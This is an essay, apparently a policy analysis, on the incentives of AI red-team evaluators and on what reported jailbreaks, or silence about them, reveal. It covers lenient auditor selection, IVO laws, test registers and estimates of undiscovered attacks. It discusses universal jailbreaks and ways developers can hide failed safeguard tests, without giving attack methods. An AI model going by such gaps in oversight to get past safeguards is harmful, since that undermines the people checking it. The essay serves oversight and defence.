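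Honest evaluators will also disagree by chance. Suppose a model has a universal jailbreak, and a competent team has a 40% chance of finding it in the time allowed. If two such teams search independently, exactly one will find it 48% of the time. A regulator that cut evaluators' pay after every such disagreement would often punish them for bad luck. Evaluators might then avoid difficult models or protect themselves by exaggerating minor findings.

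A regulator could instead plant weaknesses. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), who proposed that an employer secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. With AI, the regulator could have the developer weaken a few safeguards in the test version. An evaluator that found and reported four of five planted weaknesses would be more credible when it said it had found no others. However, the developer would have to help plant the weaknesses and could warn an evaluator it liked. Planted weaknesses might also be easier to find than real ones.

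Checking the evaluator's records would be cheaper. Logs of its requests would show how many hours it worked and which kinds of attack it tried. They can't show how well it searched, but they would expose an evaluator that charged for a thorough test and did a superficial one, which is the closest parallel to the skipped measurements in Gujarat.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms were working, and more wanted to join the new system than the researchers needed. Far fewer organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If only three are qualified, random assignment still stops the developer from picking the most lenient one, but all three will soon know every developer well. Assigning evaluators without regard to expertise would be worse, because a team that specialises in cyber-attacks may miss a dangerous answer about viruses.

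The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator had a numerical limit and could fine them or shut them down. AI developers and governments have not agreed on a limit for how easily an attacker may get past a model's safeguards. If the authority receiving a more honest report has no power to act on it, publishing the report would still inform the public, but the developer might not change anything.

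### The developer hires

Many proposals would let developers choose their evaluator, but only from private organisations that a government has approved to assess AI systems or developers. These are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has developed a version called "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, while developers pay for the oversight. Dean Ball, another advocate, compares his version to bank supervision.

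AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for such proposals before criticising them. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules go out of date quickly. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their standards.

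Verifiers who depend on developers for their income compete to please them. Suppose a state approves five verifiers, and each has an independent 30% chance of overlooking or excusing a particular weakness. There is an 83% chance that at least one of the five would do so. A developer that knows the verifiers' habits can hire one that would, whereas random assignment would keep the chance at 30%. Approving more verifiers increases competition but also makes it easier to find a lenient one.

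The threat of losing a licence, which supporters can cite as a safeguard against lenient verifiers, is only as strong as the government's ability to detect leniency. Detecting it again requires someone to repeat the tests. Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw auditors' certification, but that didn't prevent lenient audits.

### A regulator assigns or a common fund pays

If a regulator assigns the evaluator, the developer can no longer reward leniency with another contract. But the regulator gains that power, and may prefer evaluators who confirm its views or cause it little trouble. An evaluator that is sure of receiving work may also have less reason to improve. Choosing at random among qualified evaluators and tying part of their pay to accuracy, as in the Gujarat design, might address both problems. Random choice leaves officials little room for favouritism, though they would still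 decide who qualifies.

A common fund makes an evaluator's income less dependent on any one developer. Suppose six companies each put $5 million a year into a fund that pays for all evaluations. If one company leaves after a critical report, the fund loses a sixth of its income, but the evaluator that wrote the report bears only a small part of that loss. Under a direct contract with that company, the evaluator would have lost the whole fee.

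A voluntary fund is still vulnerable if several companies threaten to leave together, and companies that never join benefit from the others' spending. A compulsory levy solves both problems, although the companies would then care a lot about who manages the money. Duflo and colleagues avoided this question because they raised the money for their central fund themselves. Their experiment therefore shows what auditors do when the inspected plants don't pay them, but provides no evidence on how a fund financed by those plants would work.

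Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearing house would similarly use developers' money to reward people who report jailbreaks. The same levy could pay both evaluators and the people who report jailbreaks, but evaluators need a predictable fee, while the others need a reward that depends on what they find. Paying evaluators mainly for successful attacks would encourage them to look hard for flaws, but also to exaggerate the flaws' severity and avoid testing models that seemed secure.

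### The government tests

Staff at AISI or CAISI earn the same salary whether a model passes or fails. They can also receive classified information from their governments and test several companies' models in the same way. AISI's record of breaking safeguards is good evidence that a well-funded public body can keep up with the technology, despite critics' doubts.

Governments have other reasons to slant the results. A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may play down a weakness, and one in dispute with a company may exaggerate it. An intelligence agency might want to keep a useful attack for itself, which is a drawback of CNAS's proposal to have the National Security Agency grade jailbreaks. Supporters of government testing can answer that officials are accountable to legislatures and courts in a way that private evaluators are not, but that accountability works only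 if the legislature or a court sees the findings.

### An insurer checks

The AI Frontiers essay recommends compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a weakness may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to assess the developer carefully. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers and could look for the least demanding one, but that insurer would lose money if it judged the risk poorly.

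The incentive is strongest for losses that are fairly common and clearly the developer's responsibility. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyber-attacks by its agents. If victims of such attacks can win damages, insurers will want to know how well a developer contains its agents before they price its coverage.

Insurance works less well for rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than that each year on prevention, even though preventing the disaster would be worth far more to society. Raising the limit would help if insurers had enough capital to pay.

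An insurer also doesn't need to worry about harm for which the developer isn't liable. If a court decides that the criminal who used a jailbreak is solely responsible, the insurer pays nothing, however weak the safeguards were. An insurer that finds a serious flaw may also want to keep it private, since publication could invite claims against its client. Insurance may therefore lead to better-informed inspections without giving the public better information.

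### What the laws provide

Most of the measures that governments have adopted or proposed leave both selection and payment to the developer.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who selects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; no company has to have an audit | The company | The company |
| California's November recommendations | Not law | Possibly the state | Companies |
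| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits compulsory from January 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| Connecticut pilot | Law; up to five approved IVOs | Normally the company | Normally the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer |
| EU AI Act, official evaluations | In force | The European Commission | The European Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Apparently the company | Apparently the company |

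California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes on SB 813 of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and to consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess.

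The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an independent verification organization (IVO) accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer that gets a critical report can still hire a different evaluator the following year.

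A market rate may also be too low to pay for careful work. In Gujarat, the market rate for audits was well below the cost of doing them, because plants wanted favourable reports and had no interest in paying for accurate measurements. If AI developers come to treat audits the same way, the market rate will not cover a thorough search for attacks. A minimum number of testing hours, or a fee based on the estimated cost of the work, would protect against this.

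SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire an IVO. It gives them a small incentive to do so by making an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system. An earlier draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have made a certificate much more valuable, and so given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

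IVOs must report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding that bear on their independence. These reports let the public see who pays an IVO, but SB 813 doesn't require the IVO to publish what it found in any particular model. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the signed version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. People can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

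An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would have banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but the final digest doesn't include that ban, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer still has a reason to make a good impression. AB 1405 also restricts moves from the company to the auditor. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, auditors can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. They also can't evaluate their own earlier work.

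The rules in AB 1405 are sensible, but they resemble the certification and penalties that already existed in Gujarat. They also apply only to audits of compliance with state law, so they may not cover a firm that tries to jailbreak a model for a developer without assessing the developer's legal compliance.

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* to speed up implementation of the two laws. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. The order also asked for advice on whether the largest developers should have IVOs on site, but it did not change who selects or pays the IVOs.

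Newsom appointed four experts, including Hadfield, to advise on the recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The resulting report goes well beyond SB 813. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says the report recommends compulsory independent testing against state standards during a model's training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, adds that licensed IVOs would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings.

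The report also suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. CalMatters reports a further proposal for a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. The surcharge would finance CalCompute, a public cloud-computing service, rather than a common fund for evaluations. If companies continue to pay auditors directly, the state would have adopted only one part of the Gujarat package. Officials would still need to set an adequate fee and arrange repeat checks.

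None of these recommendations is law. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. The proposal to assign evaluators may be one of the easiest to drop during negotiations, because the report recommends only that the state consider it.

Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to have annual audits, but each developer hires its own auditor. Because the audits are mandatory, auditors have less reason to fear that a client will stop buying them altogether, but the client can still switch to another auditor.

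Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, created a pilot programme in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but wouldn't protect it completely. The AI Frontiers essay groups the programme with proposals under which developers typically choose and pay the IVO. The cap limits the number of evaluators, but a company could still pick the most lenient one approved.

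The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Direct reporting would make it harder for a developer to hide a critical finding. But the developer would normally still choose and pay the IVO, so the IVO could soften a report before sending it to anyone.

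The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Press accounts do not mention anyone outside the company who would choose or pay the auditor. A board committee could choose the auditor instead of the executives whose product is under review, as audit committees do for company accounts, but its members would still owe their duties to the company.

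Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate serious risks at EU level, or if the developer has provided insufficient information. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, demand access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses access.

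The Commission's experts don't depend on the developer for their fee, their next assignment or their access, which makes the EU's power the clearest exception to the usual arrangement. But Article 92 only lets the Commission investigate particular cases, and doesn't require it to test every model before release. For routine evaluations under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers still look for and appoint their own outside evaluators.

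## What a reported attack, or the lack of one, shows

One successful attack that other people can repeat proves that attackers can break a system. Failed attempts can't prove the opposite, because the next attempt may succeed. Outsiders often don't hear about failed attempts. They see only that nobody has published an attack, perhaps because nobody capable looked, or because someone found one and kept it secret.

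*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always contains more vulnerabilities than people have discovered. Similarly, AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every AI system it has tested. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how hard the remaining attacks are to find than whether any exist.

### What a successful attack leaves open

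The dispute over Amazon's report on Fable 5 showed that an attack can succeed and its severity still be unclear. To judge severity, a reader needs to know whether the model's help was accurate and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

The effort an attack would take a criminal is also uncertain. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) covers 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, from the stockpile of a private research group. For the 159 with known development times, the group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, but the slowest took 955. One of the slowest worked well in the laboratory but not on real targets. These times leave out the search for the flaw, which generally takes longer.

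Reports of attacks on AI can also leave out the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose ten people test a model separately. Nine give up after 40 hours each, and the tenth finds a jailbreak in six hours. A journalist could truthfully report that a tester broke the model in six hours, but the group spent 366 hours to find one jailbreak. A criminal who doesn't know which approach will work should expect to spend closer to 366 hours than six. If the tester publishes the full technique, the criminal may need only a few minutes to copy it.

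A reader also can't assume that a reported attack still works. Ablon and Bogart warn against sorting software flaws into only "alive" and "dead". Some had disappeared from a program's latest version because its developers had rewritten the code for other reasons, but could still be exploited in older versions. Others were in products that nobody maintained any more, so nobody would repair them. An AI developer may likewise fix a jailbreak in its newest model while customers go on using an older one. A report should therefore say when the attack last worked and on which version.

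### How much silence proves

Suppose a system is vulnerable, meaning here that it has a universal jailbreak that a competent tester could find. Each of n testers finds it with probability d. A tester who finds it reports it with probability r, and someone publishes that report with probability p. (In the reporting condition, p was the chance of payment.) Each tester therefore has a probability of d × r × p of producing a public report. If the testers work independently, the chance that none of them does is

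(1 − d × r × p)^n

Call this chance q. A system with no such jailbreak always produces silence, if nobody makes a false report. By Bayes' rule, a reader who at first thought the system was vulnerable with probability b should, after hearing nothing, believe it with probability

b × q / (b × q + 1 − b)

The table applies this to invented figures. The reader starts out 70% sure that the system is vulnerable, and 20 testers each have a 10% chance of finding the jailbreak.

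| Chance that a finder reports (r) | Chance of publication (p) | Chance of silence if vulnerable | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 66% |
| 100% | 30% | 54% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 12% | 22% |

In the first row, the lack of a reported attack is weak evidence that the system is secure, because there would probably be no public report even if it were vulnerable. In the last row, with the same testers and skill levels, it is strong evidence, because the public would have heard about any success. A developer that left reporting and publication at 30% would need about 233 testers to match that result.

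The values of r and p are hard to know, but many finders have good reasons to stay silent and many contracts restrict publication. The formula also assumes that each report is published or withheld independently, but a single developer may decide about all of them. Suppose every finder reports, but there is a 70% chance that the developer publishes nothing and a 30% chance that it publishes everything. If there are 20 testers and no published report, the reader's belief falls only to 63%. With a million testers, it would fall only to 62%.

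A 10% chance of success per tester may be too high. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, four of 339 participants, or about 1.2%, got past all eight questions. If independent testers had that success rate and published everything they found, silence from a group of 20 would lower a 70% belief to 65%, and silence from a group of 339 would lower it to 4%.

The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting belief. A reader impressed by AISI's record might start out 95% sure that the system is vulnerable. If none of the 20 testers in the last row reported an attack, that reader would still be 70% sure.

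Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, defines good news as a signal that should make people more optimistic whatever they believed before, unless they were already certain. One of his examples is a period in which a system doesn't fail. A lack of reported attacks is good news in this sense only if it is less likely for a vulnerable system than for a secure one. If every tester had signed an NDA that ruled out publication, there would be no reports about either kind of system. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral, because it gives a reader no reason to change their view of the system's security.

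### Testers who share methods

Twenty testers don't amount to 20 independent attempts if they use the same methods. Suppose they belong to four teams of five, and the members of each team follow the same instructions so closely that they all find the jailbreak or all miss it. They then make only four independent attempts. Even if every tester would publish a success, the absence of reports lowers the 70% belief only to 60%, rather than to the 22% that 20 independent attempts would justify.

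Most groups fall between these extremes. Members of one team still have different ideas, while separate teams may read the same papers and start with the same known attacks. The number of testers or hours is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many different approaches the testers tried.

Adding a new method may help more than adding people. Ablon and Bogart note that automated software testing often finds different flaws from manual code analysis. Similarly, expert red-teamers with automated tools found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers that bounty participants had missed.

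### Estimating undiscovered attacks from overlap

When two teams test the same system, the number of attacks that both find can help estimate how many neither has found. Suppose one team finds 30 attacks and another finds 20, with six in common. The second team found 20% of the first team's attacks. If it was equally likely to find any other attack, its 20 attacks are also about 20% of the total, which suggests that there are

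30 × 20 / 6 = 100

The teams have found 44 different attacks between them, so about 56 remain.

Shared methods make this estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 attacks, but the teams use similar tools and have 12 in common instead of six. The formula then gives a total of 50. The teams have found 38 different attacks and would conclude that only 12 remain, when the true number is 62. The estimate is also too low if some attacks are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones and miss the hard ones.

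Different specialisms have the opposite effect. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on cyber-attacks, they will find few of the same attacks even if few exist. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. An overlap of four would give an estimate of 150, and an overlap of eight would give 75.

Ablon and Bogart give two possible explanations for a small overlap. Flaws may be so plentiful that two teams rarely find the same one, or each flaw may be very hard to find, or both. If flaws are plentiful, repairing one protects users only modestly, because an attacker can find another.

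Ablon and Bogart also describe a long-running disagreement among security experts over how plentiful software flaws are. Bruce Schneier considers them plentiful, while Dan Geer has argued that they are scarce enough for the US government to corner the market in them. If jailbreaks were scarce, a well-funded bounty might eventually find most of them. If they are plentiful, a bounty may be more useful for revealing general weaknesses than for removing individual jailbreaks.

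Such an estimate requires both teams' lists and a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Developers that run bounties are well placed to collect the lists, but paying only the first finder discourages the duplicate reports that the estimate depends on. A small payment for independent duplicates would preserve that information.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same software flaw. Ablon and Bogart, of the American research organisation RAND, looked at how often flaws in the private stockpile became public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery when at least two parties had independently reported the same flaw.

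| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Those in a private group's stockpile | Those in the developers' records |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw |
| Rate within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.76% | 10.2% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

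Herr and colleagues found second reports for 340 of the 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate for OpenSSL was only 3.5%, but that is two flaws out of 57.

The studies disagree partly because they examined different flaws. The private group wanted flaws to use in operations, and Ablon and Bogart believe its collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold. Such flaws may be harder to find than those typically reported to Google, and the people looking for them may use different techniques from people who look for flaws to report. Bugcrowd, a bounty company, gave Herr and colleagues figures suggesting that difficulty or severity matters. A second person had reported 16.9% of the flaws in its most severe category, but 28.1% of those in the next most severe.

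The studies also selected their flaws differently. Herr and colleagues included only flaws that someone had reported or recorded, so their data left out flaws that everybody had missed or kept secret. The RAND data included flaws that outsiders had never disclosed.

Ablon and Bogart's data also give no single rate of rediscovery, because the result depends heavily on the period chosen. They imagined an owner who regularly removes publicly known flaws from the stockpile, and measured the share of the remaining flaws that became public before the next clear-out. The median share was 5.76% with yearly clear-outs, while about 40% of the collection became public over 14 years with no clear-outs.

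Most of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues could observe came between the first report of a flaw and its public repair, because people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. A slow repair leaves more time for a second report, which raises the measured rate. They also had to correct their earlier version, which *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* summarises and which gave a rate of 15% to 20% within a year. They had mistakenly counted some duplicates in the Chrome records that Google's testing software had generated automatically or that one person had submitted more than once. Anyone who compares jailbreaks found by automated tools could make the same mistake.

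Neither study could count rediscoveries that nobody reported, so the true rates are probably higher. Even some publicly reported rediscoveries are missing from the official records. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other, but only one of them is credited in OpenSSL's records.

These rates may not hold for jailbreaks, which could be easier or harder to rediscover than software flaws. But they show that public silence can be weak evidence that no flaw exists. By Ablon and Bogart's median estimate, about 94% of the live flaws in the private stockpile would remain non-public after a year. Someone who was 70% sure that one such flaw existed would still be 69% sure after a year without a public report.

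### When a company's silence is bad news

When a developer has tested its own model and doesn't publish the result, a customer may be able to infer something from that decision.

Suppose three developers have each tested a model. The testers needed 100 hours to break the first model, 50 for the second and ten for the third. Each developer can prove its result but can't fake a better one. If all three stay silent, customers will assume the average, about 53 hours. The first developer then gains by publishing its 100 hours. Customers now know that the other two average 30 hours, so the second developer gains by publishing its 50. Only the third remains silent, and customers can work out that its model lasted ten hours.

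Milgrom developed this argument, as did Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In Milgrom's version, a salesman may hide facts about a product but may not lie about them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

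Developers don't disclose everything, partly because disclosure has drawbacks, such as the danger of publishing a working jailbreak. That doesn't explain why a developer would withhold the bare fact that testers had succeeded.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers another explanation. Managers may withhold information, even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings, because outsiders may not know whether they have any to disclose. With AI, customers may not know whether a test took place, so a developer with a bad result can look like one that never ran a test.

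Suppose there are 100 developers, half with strong safeguards and half with weak ones. Sixty of them, again half strong and half weak, run a test that always gives the right answer. The 30 that pass publish their results. The other 70, of which 30 failed and 40 ran no test, publish nothing. Twenty of these 70 have strong safeguards, so a customer who hears nothing from a developer should estimate a 29% chance that its safeguards are strong. Developers that failed stay silent because publishing would lower that estimate to zero.

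This hurts the developers that ran no test. Half of them have strong safeguards, but customers can't tell them apart from the 30 that failed. If 90 of the 100 developers had run the test, only five of the 55 that published nothing would have strong safeguards, or 9%. The more common testing becomes, the more suspicious customers should be of a developer that publishes nothing.

A developer can also hide a bad result when tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests occasionally fail to give a clear answer. A seller who knows that the product is poor stays silent, and buyers can't rule out that the test was inconclusive. An evaluation that ended after a week because the evaluators ran out of time could give a developer the same excuse.

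A developer can also run many tests and publish only the good results. Suppose its safeguards are weak and have a 30% chance of passing any one test. If it runs ten independent tests, the safeguards have about an 85% chance of passing at least two. If the developer advertises two passes, customers who don't know about the other tests will think the safeguards are strong. If they knew it had run ten, they could assume the safeguards had failed the other eight.

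### Registering tests in advance

If outsiders knew which tests had taken place, a developer could no longer hide a bad result by staying silent. A later model, in Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, supports this idea. In that model, a company withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information.

A public register of red-team tests could give outsiders that knowledge. Before a test began, the developer or evaluator would record the model version, the active safeguards, the kinds of attack, the planned number of testers and hours, and what would count as a success. They would also set a date for publishing the result and would have to publish it whether or not anyone broke the system, though they could withhold working prompts and harmful answers.

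With a register, customers in the example with 100 developers would see that 30 had tested and published nothing, and could assume that those 30 had failed. They would also see that 40 had not tested, and would put the chance that those developers had strong safeguards at 50% instead of 29%. Developers that haven't tested therefore have a reason to support a register, while those with hidden failures have a reason to oppose it.

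Medical researchers register clinical trials for similar reasons, and some AI researchers already file their plans in advance, as Rehse and colleagues did for their experiments on novelty bonuses. Defining success beforehand would also help with borderline cases, such as the entry in Anthropic's public challenge that needed different adjustments for different questions, because the developer could not tighten the definition after seeing the result.

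A developer might not want to register a test of an unreleased model, because doing so could reveal the model. An independent body could keep the entry sealed until the model's release or a fixed date, whichever came first. Without the fixed date, a developer could hide a test by delaying or cancelling the release.

It would be harder to stop a developer from trying a test in private and registering it only if the model passed. A rule could require developers to register every test above a certain size, and auditors with access to internal records could look for unregistered ones. Outside evaluators could refuse to start work until the developer had registered the test. A developer could still split a large test into small ones, so the rule would have to count related tests as one.

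In the formula, a register would bring r and p close to 100% for organised tests and let readers see n. It would not raise d, so a developer could still fill the register with easy tests in which few attacks would succeed. It also would not cover criminals, or hobbyists who come across an attack without planning a test. A bounty could appear as a single entry listing the number of active participants and all the duplicate reports. That entry would also provide the data needed to estimate the number of undiscovered attacks.

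### What to check before trusting a red-team result

A claim that testers broke a model, or failed to, is hard to interpret without the following facts:

- **The system:** which version they tested, when, and with which safeguards switched on.
- **The definition of success:** how many questions the attack had to answer, how accurately and how reliably.
- **The search:** how many people took part, what skills, access and computing power they had, how long they spent, and how many different approaches they tried.
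- **Independence:** who chose and paid the testers, and who decided what they could publish.
- **Other tests:** whether anyone else tested the same system, and what happened to those results.
- **Confirmation:** whether someone else has repeated a successful attack, and whether it still works after the repair.

Anthropic gives only some of these facts with its claim that testers found no universal jailbreak before Fable 5's release. The claim doesn't rule out narrower successes, such as the jailbreak that CNAS says AISI developed. That jailbreak may not have worked on enough kinds of request to count as universal, but readers can't check this without knowing the testers' definition.
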